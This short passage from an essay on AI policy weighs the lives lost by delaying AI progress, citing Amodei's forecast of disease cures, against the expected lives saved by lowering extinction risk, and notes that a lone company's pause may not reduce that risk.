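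Delay also harms people who would benefit from AI. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) predicts that AI could cure most major diseases within 5 to 10 years, and recalls that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. If a six-week delay postponed treatments that would save 1,000 lives a week, 6,000 more people would die. Counting only lives, the delay would still be worthwhile if it lowered the chance of human extinction by one in a million, which would save about 8,000 lives on average. But a company that pauses alone while its rivals continue may not reduce the risk even that much.
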